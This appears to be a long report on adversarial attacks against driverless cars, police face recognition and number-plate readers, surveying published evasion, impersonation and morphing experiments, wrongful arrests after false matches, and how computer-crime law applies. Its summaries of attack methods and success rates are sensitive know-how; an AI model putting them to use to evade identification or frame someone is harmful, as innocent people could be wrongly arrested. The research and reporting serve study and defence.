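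The resulting error could also pass for an ordinary one, so an operator whose car brakes for no obvious reason has many innocent explanations to consider before looking for a patch. By 2023, Safe Street Rebel had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders by cars that nobody had coned. In one, dozens of robotaxis gathered in a cul-de-sac and clogged the street, much as Walz's 50 cars did two years later. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars obstructed rescue operations. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stopped in traffic lanes and blocked important streets in the city.

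The record also over-represents people who want attention. The cone protesters invited reporters along, and Walz announced his prank himself about three months later. Someone trying to injure a passenger would have good reason to keep quiet. Official records may also miss incidents that nobody publicises. After people damaged Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, the police referred questions to the company and did not know whether anyone had filed an incident report, according to Fortune (2025).

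Suppose there had been five computed attacks, each with a 10% chance that someone would recognise it and make it public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each attack instead had a 50% chance of being recognised and made public, which is more plausible for a crash with serious injuries than for a puzzling stop, the chance of hearing about none would be about 3%. A lack of reports would therefore be stronger evidence against a series of attacks that caused serious crashes than against a series that caused unexplained stops.

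## Experiments in deceiving face recognition and number-plate readers

Unlike an attack on a car, which can injure someone directly, an attack on a police search produces only a name or a number plate, and the harm depends on whose it is. Evasion only keeps the attacker's own record off the list of candidates, whereas impersonation directs police to a particular other person. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) also describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker matches another identity in the system but doesn't choose which one.

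### How many strangers match by chance

The false-match rate is the probability that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. When a phone compares a face with a single stored template, this is also the chance that a random stranger unlocks it in one try. A police search makes a comparison for every record in the gallery:

expected false matches = records in the gallery × false-match rate.

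A search of ten million records with a false-match rate of one in a million should return about ten wrong people. That size is realistic, since Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reports that NIST's largest test with police photographs used 12 million identities. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of returning no wrong people is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 records, the expected number of wrong people falls to 0.1, and the chance of returning at least one is just under 10%.

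If the gallery contains the offender's own record, an undisguised offender will probably top the list, with about ten strangers lower down. A disguise that defeats the match with that record may change who the strangers are, but about ten will still score above the threshold, and one of them will now top the list. The offender only wanted to avoid recognition and may never learn who that person is.

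Framing a chosen person is much harder. That person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, so the attacker has to create the match, and it must score higher than the ten accidental matches to top the list. The attack can't work if the person isn't in the gallery.

Some faces resemble many others, so they produce more accidental matches. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed "master faces" that exploit this. An attacker can buy access to the commercial service behind a recognition system and use its similarity scores to work out which faces would match the most people. In tests on systems that included some built on Amazon Rekognition, master faces succeeded within 30 tries up to 9.5 times as often as the false-match rate would predict.

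The absolute success rate was still low. At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, thirty random faces have about a 0.03% chance of getting into an account, and 9.5 times that is less than 0.3%. A master face also matches anyone close to it, so using one as the probe in a police search might add strangers to the list of matches, but it wouldn't single out a person the attacker wanted to target.

### Evasion with glasses, make-up and screens

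Evasion is easier than impersonation because an evader can shift their face's template in any direction, as long as it ends up far enough from their own record, while an impersonator has to shift it towards one particular person's template. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, attribute the low success of many earlier impersonation patches to poor transfer from one model to another. Their method avoids this problem by querying the target model repeatedly, which few people could do with a police system. They tested it on digital images.

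In the best-known experiment, which covered both goals, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed a computed pattern in the shape of spectacle frames in 2016 and fixed it to an ordinary pair of glasses. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reproduces an example in which the researcher Lujo Bauer wore such frames to impersonate the actor Milla Jovovich. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, the team also impersonated people on a commercial system without knowing how the system worked. *Invisible Mask* (2018) objected that the frames were conspicuous and that an attacker had to make a new pair for each target.

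Later researchers tried light and make-up. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test with 50 subjects in which a team projected patterns onto faces to try to deceive two open-source systems and one commercial system. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), researchers computed where to apply natural-looking make-up and filmed participants with two cameras that imitated live surveillance. The system recognised participants in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with computed make-up. It therefore failed in more than half the frames even without make-up, but computing where to apply the make-up reduced recognition far more than applying it at random.

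Newer evasion studies have moved towards black-box attacks. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) presents a forehead patch that also deceived a second model. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) tests a pattern displayed on a phone held near the face against commercial services and a commercial camera. Neither study tried to make the attacker match a chosen person.

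### Impersonation in front of a camera

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, projected a computed pattern of light onto five people and five dummies or masks, trying to make face recognition models match them to a target. They tested the open models ArcFace, MobileFace and FaceNet, and kept the best of three photographs from each attempt. An attempt succeeded if that photograph's similarity to the target exceeded 0.28 for ArcFace, 0.21 for MobileFace or 0.43 for FaceNet.

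Nearly every attempt succeeded. On real people, grey patterns computed for ArcFace scored an average of 0.67 on ArcFace itself and 0.56 on MobileFace. The weakest combination, patterns computed for FaceNet and tested on MobileFace, still averaged 0.31.

However, these thresholds are loose for a search. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) lists almost identical values for models with the same names and gives a false-match rate of 0.1%. At that rate, searching a gallery of ten million faces would produce 10,000 false matches, so a target who only just passed would rank below thousands of strangers. A score of 0.67 might well put the target near the top, but the attacker needed ArcFace's weights to get it.

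Jiang and colleagues also submitted one photograph of each of the ten subjects to three commercial services. They reported only the average confidence scores, which were 70.2% for Face++, 80.7% for Baidu and 45.8% for Tencent. By the thresholds that Huang and colleagues list, the Face++ average would pass at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 100,000, and the Tencent average would pass at 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 10,000. The success rate against these services is unknown because the averages don't show how many of the ten photographs passed.

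A mask can deceive face recognition without a computed pattern if it copies the target's face well enough. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, tested custom three-dimensional masks on phones and tablets from four manufacturers, with 30 attempts per device. The success rate ranged from 37% to 83% by manufacturer and averaged 64%, while flat copies failed. The devices were commercial products, but the customised mask reproduced only one person's face and costs about $2,000. Such a mask might also deceive witnesses. Chen and colleagues cite a 2010 bank robbery in the United States in which a realistic mask led to the arrest of an innocent person.

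In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a stage illusion instead. They reflected a second face off a sheet of glass between the camera and the first face, so that the camera recorded a mixture of the two. They did this with 100 identities and analysed 8,482 video frames. The first face was a photograph on a laptop screen rather than a live person. They tested only open-source models, not commercial recognition systems.

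The table breaks their results down into the percentage of frames showing evasion, a match with the chosen target, and a match with an uninvolved third person, at false-match rates of 5% and 1%. The evasion rates were practically the same at both.

| Model | Evasion | Chosen target, 5% | Third person, 5% | Chosen target, 1% | Third person, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 43.1 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
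| VGG-Face | 42.8 | 6.1 | 20.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| buffalo_l | 34.6 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| AdaFace | 35.1 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| MagFace | 44.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ArcFace, the attack matched a third person almost four times as often as the target at the looser setting, and never matched the target at the stricter one. Someone who tries to frame one person could therefore implicate someone else. But even the stricter setting is far too loose for a police search, since its 1% false-match rate would return 100,000 strangers from a gallery of ten million.

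The per-frame rates also understate the risk if someone picks a single still from a video. With ArcFace at the 1% setting, 81 of the 100 videos contained at least one frame that the model accepted as someone else.

### Detecting disguises

Phones and border gates often use a liveness check, which is meant to distinguish a living face from a photograph, screen or mask. Chen and colleagues tested one that uses an ordinary camera. It accepted 99% of the mask presentations when neither the wearer nor the copied face had appeared in its training data. Their own detector probes the face with radar and sound, because a mask responds differently from living skin. It accepted 4.8% of the masks and rejected 8.7% of the real faces. The 14 participants sat about 20 centimetres from the sensors, so the detector could protect a door or a phone, but could not check faces filmed from across a shop.

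Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested three liveness detectors on faces shown on a screen, which a liveness detector should reject. The detectors accepted 80% to 96% of strongly attacked frames, but they also accepted 90% to 95% of frames with no attack. Much of the result therefore comes from weak detectors.

*Face De-Identification* (2026) describes 3D-printed textures that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. Combining anti-spoofing detectors may help. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* describes a NIST test in which four of the best detectors performed better together than any one of them alone.

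### From unlocking a phone to searching a gallery

Most of these impersonation tests concern one-to-one verification, as in unlocking a phone, where the attacker succeeds if the match score exceeds the threshold. In a police search, the impersonated person must also rank above everyone else in the gallery, which may include the attacker. In the reflection experiment, even at the 1% setting, the models matched the original person in 26% to 57% of frames, so a search could return both people.

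Security footage may also differ from the images used in the experiments. Jiang and colleagues worked in an office with fixed lighting, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka placed the camera within a metre of the screen. A security camera may record the face from above, at a distance and in poor light, which would blur a fine pattern. Poor footage also lowers the offender's match score against their own record, so it tends to help evasion and hinder impersonation. It gives a human reviewer less detail for rejecting a wrong candidate.

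Human review should work better against computed impersonation than against accidental matches. A reviewer who compared Bauer in patterned glasses with a photograph of Jovovich would not take them for the same person. An accidental match comes from searching millions of faces for the ones most like the probe. The stranger whom an evader leaves at the top of the list may therefore be harder for a reviewer to rule out than a person someone tried to frame, unless the impersonator wore a realistic mask.

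An attacker could avoid the camera by giving police a doctored image. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, created synthetic faces that look unlike the target to people but match the target in software. After a single set of 100 images was submitted in advance, more than 93% of the attacks succeeded against Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold. This is strong evidence that an attack can defeat a commercial service, but the test was one-to-one, and a reviewer could notice that the faces look different.

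None of these experiments combined a police-sized gallery, security-camera footage and a human reviewer, so their success rates can't be read as the chance of getting someone arrested.

### One photograph that matches two people

An attacker can also target the gallery, the stored photographs that a recognition system compares faces against. NIST's *FRVT MORPH* (2020) defines morphing as blending two or more people's faces into a single photograph, which can closely resemble each of those people. If an agency accepts the photograph for an identity document, two people can use the same document.

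Simple geometry shows why this works. Suppose the two people's templates are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. If the morph's template lies halfway between them, it is at 45° to each, and its similarity to both is cos 45°, or about 0.71. A new photograph never matches an old one perfectly, but one that would score 0.6 against an ordinary stored photograph would score roughly 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.42 against the morph, well above the 0.28 threshold for ArcFace. A real morph won't fall exactly halfway, but this margin allows for some deviation.

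NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures how often a morph matches both people whose faces it combines, at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000. Results presented by Mei Ngan of NIST in 2026 showed that several leading developers' systems had become much better at recognising people over seven years but hardly any better at resisting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

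Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* explains that these can be accurate on morphs made with familiar types of software but do much worse with unfamiliar methods. Others compare the suspect photograph with a second, trusted one. A leading detector of this kind, which Ngan gives as an example, catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags one genuine photograph in a hundred.

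That false-alarm rate matters because morphs are probably rare. If a million applications include 100 morphs, the detector finds 72 and also flags about 10,000 genuine photographs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases later. Searching the whole gallery could also help, since a photograph that closely matches several people is suspicious.

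For police, the risk depends on where the gallery came from. Officers usually take custody photographs themselves, so there is little opportunity to submit a morph. Document databases are more exposed if applicants supply their own pictures. Suppose Anna's passport photograph is a morph of her and Beth. Footage of Beth committing a crime could then lead police to Anna's record. If Anna lent Beth her identity, she is not a random victim. To frame Anna without her cooperation, Beth would have to get the morph stored under Anna's name, for example through a false application or an accomplice with access to the database.

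Huang and colleagues studied a similar attack on workplace systems, in which an employee submits a photograph of themselves that has been altered to match an outsider as well. The alteration uses small computed changes rather than a visible blend. The researchers tested digital images on three commercial services and counted a success only if the image matched both people. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the attack succeeded in 62.1% of cases on Aliyun, 58.4% on Tencent and 68.3% on Face++. At 1 in 1,000, the figures were 89.6%, 80.3% and 84.4%. A stricter threshold therefore helps, but the researchers did not report results at the one-in-a-million rate that a large gallery might need.

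An insider who can edit the gallery may not need to deceive the face recognition system. Swapping the names on two records would send police to the wrong person even if the system matched every face correctly, and a morph detector would not flag either photograph.

### Unreadable plates and wrong plates

Evasion and impersonation in face recognition have counterparts in number-plate reading. A reader may fail to read a plate, so police lose a sighting of that car, or it may mistake the plate for another car's and record the other car at that place and time, though its owner may have been elsewhere.

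In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a printed border that surrounds the plate without covering it. They designed one version to prevent correct readings and another to make the reader output a chosen plate number. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software. The researchers designed the white-box attack for a single car and plate and tested it against one open-source reader. They chose not to test commercial systems, to avoid enabling real harm.

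Across all the physical tests, the first version reduced correct readings by 49.2%, and by 60% in full sunlight. The second made the plate reader output the chosen number in 13.8% of images, and in 17.8% at dusk. When a camera flash lit the reflective plate at night, the first version instead raised correct readings by 35%, probably because the border helped the software find the plate. Neither version has been tested on infrared cameras.

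The chosen number differed from the real one in only two characters, which limits whom an attacker could frame this way. Plates with three letters followed by four digits allow about 176 million combinations, but only 5,061 of them differ from a given plate in exactly two characters. If plates were assigned at random, the chance that a particular enemy's plate was among them would be about 1 in 35,000. An attacker with no particular victim in mind could choose any car with one of those numbers. Even the version meant only to prevent correct readings sometimes produced wrong numbers, some of which could belong to real cars.

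Kalidasu and Ganapathy also compare earlier studies. Zha and colleagues projected spots of light onto the plate and reported 91.4% success at physical impersonation, also with full knowledge of the model. Several other studies altered the image after the camera had taken it, which requires access to the police system or something close to it. An earlier attack with a printed border was physically tested on only one image, taken under ideal conditions.

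Making a plate reader mistake one car for another is harder in one respect than fooling the drone in the CHAI experiment, which accepted a civilian car as a police car because of its lettering. Every character the reader outputs has to match the other car's plate. The error is also easier to catch than a false face match. If the attack uses a printed border, the stored photograph still shows the real plate, so an officer who opens it can see the mistake in seconds. But someone who searches old records for every sighting of a plate may look only at the text and miss the error.

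## Wrongful arrests after false matches

Police in the United States have repeatedly arrested people after face recognition software returned the wrong name, and lawsuits have made public much of how this happens. The experiments on face recognition didn't go beyond the wrong name. Nobody has reported an adversarial attack in any of the cases below. The software picked out an innocent person, apparently by accident, and officers skipped checks that could have cleared that person. Someone who planted a false match could exploit the same failures.

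### Two arrests from security footage

The most detailed account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Florida. It sets out his claims against the police and summarises earlier cases, including that of Robert Williams in Detroit. Because it gives only one side's account, much of what follows about Dillon is alleged rather than proved.

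Williams's case is the best known of the early ones. After a man stole designer watches from a shop in 2018, face recognition software flagged Williams's driving-licence photograph as a likely match, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Detroit police used a photo line-up to confirm the match, arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he learned that the arrest rested on the "facial recognition lineup" alone. He sued, and the settlement changed Detroit's rules on warrants.

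Dillon's case began on 2 November 2023, when a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Dillon's lawyer told the public broadcaster WUSF that police collected security footage the next day and sent it to neighbouring agencies (*How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026)). The Jacksonville sheriff's office searched for the man's face in FACES, a Florida database that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photographs. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would return about 38 images of the wrong people.

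The search returned Dillon as a possible match. The investigating officer noted that a sergeant had reported a "93% match", according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. The figure was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage.

The officer then put Dillon's photograph in a line-up, and a restaurant employee picked it. The complaint alleges that the employee had not seen the crime. The officer applied for an arrest warrant on 31 July 2024, almost nine months after the incident.

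The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists what he allegedly left out of the application. A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a "regular", but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of number-plate records had not shown his car near the restaurant around that date. Plate readers cover only some roads, so this did not prove he was elsewhere, but it was consistent with the other evidence that he was not the suspect.

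Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged his truck's title for bail. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, while the complaint refers to months of prosecution. Dillon said it took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record. The two Jacksonville agencies told ABC News they could not comment.

### Why a line-up may not confirm a match

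Police also had a line-up identification of each man, which apparently confirmed the match. According to the complaint, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the software selects a candidate who looks like the offender, and police then choose the other photographs, called fillers, to look like the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore usually resemble the offender more closely than any filler does, and a witness who picks the closest face will pick the candidate.

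Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the candidate is the offender, and that a witness picks the offender from a line-up 70% of the time. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the offender than the fillers do, the witness might pick them 5% of the time. The chance that a picked suspect is guilty would then be

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 61%.

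Now suppose the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick half the time. Replacing 0.05 with 0.5 gives 13%, so the line-up has barely raised the probability from the original 10%. An officer who expects the usual 61% will be badly overconfident.

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police arrested after line-ups of this kind. In other cases an officer only compared the two photographs, which has the same weakness. According to the ACLU's complaint, even professional face examiners make errors in about 30% of simulated tasks.

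Officers also missed or ignored differences that anyone could see. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, note that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Officers might therefore accept a computed impersonation that a careful reviewer would reject.

### Offenders with false identities

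Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank frauds from April and May 2025 in which a woman had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. Face recognition software returned Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a possible match.

Her lawsuit alleges that the probe image was the photograph on the fake card, not a still from the bank's cameras, and that the detective failed to disclose this. It also alleges that he knew she lived in Tennessee, had never visited North Dakota and did not fit the description of the woman in the footage. According to the suit, police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the result too weak to support charges by itself.

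US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. She faced eight felony charges and spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records placing her more than 1,200 miles from the crime. TechSpot reports that she spent six months in custody, though July to Christmas Eve is slightly less. She lost her home, her car and her dog, and is suing the city and the detective for $10 million.

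If the allegation about the probe is true, an attacker could choose the image police search with by putting it on a forged identity card, without needing patterned glasses or a projector to fool a camera. The synthetic faces with which Kim and colleagues deceived Amazon's software suggest how an attacker might exploit this, though their test doesn't show that such a face would still work after being printed on a card and searched against millions of others.

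None of the reports suggests that the woman in Fargo tried anything like this. The simplest explanation is that the card showed her own face and Lipps looks like her.

Kimberlee Williams's case also involved a false identity. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. The impostor did not use the identity of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma.

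A bank investigator sent an image of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. Montgomery County police learned only that "facial recognition software" had identified her, not who had run the search or how. The investigator then told police in the other two counties that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case, which made a single match of unknown origin begin to look like the result of a police investigation.

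The detectives thought the photographs looked alike but, according to Yu and Wessler, did not check whether she could have been in Maryland or follow up a name on one of the fraudulent cheques. Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants during a routine identity check in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail. Someone could have framed her without deceiving the software, because an email falsely reporting a match would have looked the same to the detectives as a real one.

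### Time in jail

The table shows how long eight people spent in custody and how police had checked each match. The figures come from the ACLU's complaint, Yu and Wessler, TechSpot and, for Woodruff, Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

| Person | Visual check after the match | Time held |
|---|---|---|
| Porcha Woodruff | Line-up | 10 hours |
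| Robert Dillon | Line-up | Overnight |
| Robert Williams | Line-up | About 30 hours |
| Michael Oliver | Line-up | 3 days |
| Nijeer Parks | Comparison by an officer | 10 days |
| Jalil Richardson | Line-up | Nearly 3 months |
| Angela Lipps | Not reported | Over 5 months in most accounts |
| Kimberlee Williams | Comparison by officers | 6 months |

The three longest detentions began with a warrant from another state. These people had unusually strong alibis because they lived far from the crime, but they also had to wait in jail for a transfer, far from the detectives who could have checked those alibis. Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, lost his job, his home and custody of his children before Florida prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

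### The Osorio ruling

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. His lawsuit accuses detective Ryan Kilmer of identifying him by face recognition alone and failing to verify the result, although the department's policy treated matches only as leads. Osorio went to jail for an unreported length of time. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the suspect presented the cheque.

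On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

Kilmer also invoked qualified immunity, which protects officials from claims for damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that Osorio had shown no such violation. Meredith held that immunity did not shield the detective at this stage. When a defendant asks for dismissal this early, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would make a valid case. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still win. The ruling is by a single trial judge, so other courts can disagree.

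A warrant would normally help an officer in such a suit, because a judge approved the arrest. But Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Dillon's lawyers make the same argument. In both cases, the court has to decide whether the application would still have shown probable cause if it had included the missing facts. If not, the officer may lose the warrant's protection.

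Officers have concealed the use of face recognition before. Randal Reid was arrested in Georgia on a Louisiana warrant, though he had never been to Louisiana. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the sheriff's office had also obtained warrants against two other people over the same theft, then withdrawn them. None of the sworn statements mentioned face recognition. The judge who signed the warrants knew only of "a credible source". Reid sued and settled for $200,000.

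In 2025, federal judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit against the Detroit officer, although she called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons". Unlike Osorio, by his own account, Woodruff had been picked out by a witness as well as by software. If that difference is enough to protect officers, the Osorio ruling will do little to help people arrested after a misleading line-up.

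Liability is also unclear when several agencies share a search. Dillon first sued the Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES, along with the Jacksonville agencies. The Pinellas office replied that its results "are never 'matches'", that its training makes this clear, and that liability rests solely with any officer who arrests someone based on a result. The amended complaint no longer names the office as a defendant, but it does name the sergeant who allegedly passed on the result as a "93% match".

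### How many cases there are

The ACLU keeps the best running count of these arrests. In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people by name, with the place and month of each arrest. Richardson's case became public that June, and the ACLU now counts 15. Its lawyers represent some of these people and campaign against the technology, but anyone can check the list against the public record.

Osorio is not among the 14 or mentioned in the part of the complaint that describes other cases, so the total is at least 16. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, describes the case of Harvey Murphy, whom a company's software wrongly matched with an armed robber. He isn't on the list either, perhaps because it covers police reliance on the technology and the error began with a company. That distinction is not clear-cut, though, because an unknown member of an email list ran the search that implicated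 Kimberlee Williams.

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville case, involving a 38-year-old man given the pseudonym "Nick". He may be a new addition to the list, but the pseudonym makes this hard to confirm.

Cases also take a long time to become public. The complaint gives the dates of arrest and publication for six recent cases. The delay ranged from four months for Trevis Williams to nearly five years for Kimberlee Williams, with a median of about a year. Many arrests from 2026 may therefore still be unknown, and people whose warrants never mentioned face recognition may not know that it contributed to their arrest.

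Calculating an error rate from this count requires knowing how many searches police make and how many lead to arrests. Sixteen wrongful arrests in seven years would be very few if police had made millions of searches with proper checks, but the known cases aren't enough to determine whether they did.

### Rules on corroboration

Florence and Jacksonville Beach both had written policies that treated a match as only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's order requires officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination". According to the complaint, the order doesn't specify what other evidence officers need, when a probe image is too poor to use or what they must tell a judge. An officer could honestly believe that a line-up satisfies the requirement.

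Under Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, the city's police may no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. By the ACLU's account, the Jacksonville Beach police had only a match and a line-up against Dillon, so Detroit's rule would have stopped them. As Yu and Wessler describe it, the rule concerns line-ups. The Maryland detectives added only their own comparison of the photographs to the match, so a force that copied Detroit's rule would need to exclude that kind of comparison too.

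More than 20 US jurisdictions ban police use of face recognition, and several states restrict it. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in warrant applications. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes regulating the technology through a special type of warrant.

The evidence on whether officers follow the rules is poor. Court cases arise when something goes wrong, so they can show that a policy failed but not how often it works. West Fargo police reportedly doubted the Lipps match, which hints that some officers treat a match as a lead. According to Lipps's lawsuit, Fargo police had no policy, training or oversight. To measure compliance, researchers would need a sample of ordinary searches, including those that did not lead to an arrest.

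Courts can enforce corroboration by excluding evidence, which protects innocent people who happen to resemble a suspect but can also weaken the case against someone who is guilty. In an Ohio murder case, a trial judge decided that a match from Clearview, a commercial face-search company, did not amount to probable cause. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that two Cleveland police employees involved in the search testified that they had never received training in face recognition.

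Disclosure would help defendants challenge false matches. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale after a FACES search returned him as a low-confidence match. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the courts did not give him enough information before trial to challenge the system. Fan argues for pretrial notice and disclosure. A defendant who can't examine the probe image or the list of candidates can't show that the software made a mistake, and is even less likely to discover that someone tampered with the image.

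### A false gun alert

The same kind of failure can happen outside face recognition, and much faster. In October 2025, an AI system monitoring camera footage at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's crisp packet as a gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, but found no weapon.

Security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not know this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for help. The human review had worked, but its result had not reached the people acting on the alert.

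There is no sign that anyone tried to deceive the detector. Doing so would be an appearing attack, and the attacker would not need to match a particular person's face. The danger would also be more immediate, because officers who believe that a student has a gun may have only minutes to look for evidence to the contrary, while police in Dillon's case had almost nine months to look for evidence of his innocence.

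## Which offences cover deceiving a machine

If someone deliberately caused a false match in a police recognition system, or made a driverless car brake for a nonexistent obstacle, most of the offences prosecutors might charge would be older than the technology. Legislators wrote some of them to cover breaking into computers, and others to cover endangering road users or lying to the police. Neither group clearly covers placing a strip of tape that a driver would ignore but a car would misread.

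### The founder and the shoplifter

Calo and colleagues tested the CFAA on invented cases based on real research. In one, an engineer at a driverless-car company finds a way to deface a stop sign so that a driverless car speeds up instead of stopping. The founder takes the company's fleet off the road and defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars fails to recognise a defaced sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone. In another case, a shoplifter wears make-up that makes face recognition software misidentify her as someone else, though staff and customers would still recognise her.

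The Act's damage offence requires a "transmission" and damage "without authorization". The argument for applying it to the founder is that he sent information from the sign to the car and put the public at risk. The Act would almost certainly apply if he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software. The argument against is that he only changed the car's surroundings. He didn't bypass any security measure, and the camera recorded the sign as its makers intended. Calo and colleagues thought the two arguments might be equally strong.

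The Act doesn't define "transmission", but courts have accepted that it covers both the internet and physical media such as USB sticks, according to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020). The most useful precedent for a prosecutor is *United States v. Mitra* (2005), in which a federal appeals court applied the Act to a man who had used a radio signal to jam a dispatch system for police and emergency calls. Calo and colleagues believe courts read the Act more broadly when public safety is at stake.

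*Mitra* would better support a prosecution for using a laser than one for using a sticker. A laser aimed at a LiDAR sends a timed signal to a receiver, much as a radio transmitter does, and so does a device that counterfeits satellite signals. A sticker only reflects the light that falls on it. The written signs that misled vision-language models are "commands" in the everyday sense, unlike a pattern of black and white rectangles, but they too reach the car only because its camera is pointing at them. None of the rulings that Calo and colleagues discuss concerned a message of that kind.

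Whether deceiving a machine counts as "damage" is just as uncertain. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, software or a system. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that deceiving a trained model is unlikely to qualify, because it deletes or corrupts no files and leaves the system as usable as before. But they were considering a customer who sends doctored images to an online recognition service and gets wrong answers back. A car that stops for a phantom can't be used until the phantom disappears, and a prosecutor could call that a loss of availability.

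Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a federal appeals court held that bulk calls and emails to a company could count as damage because they reduced its ability to use its own systems. A car that records signs might also store the false one, and a prosecutor could argue that this impairs the car's data.

According to Calo and colleagues, the damage must also cost at least $5,000, injure someone, threaten public health or safety, or meet one of a few other conditions. A stop-sign attack would easily meet this requirement.

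### Two rulings on authorised access

*United States v. Kane* favours the defence. Two gamblers discovered that a complicated sequence of button presses made a video poker machine pay a winning hand again at a higher stake than they had bet. They won hundreds of thousands of dollars. The government charged them under the CFAA but did not allege that they had physically tampered with the machines, as Orrick's *Let the Chips Fall Where They May* (2013) points out.

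In October 2012, a magistrate recommended dismissing those charges. Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013) explains the magistrate's reasoning that the two had not exceeded their authorised access, because gamblers agree to no terms of use and only the software sets the limits of play. By analogy, someone who shows a car an odd sign has only used the road in a way the car's engineers did not foresee.

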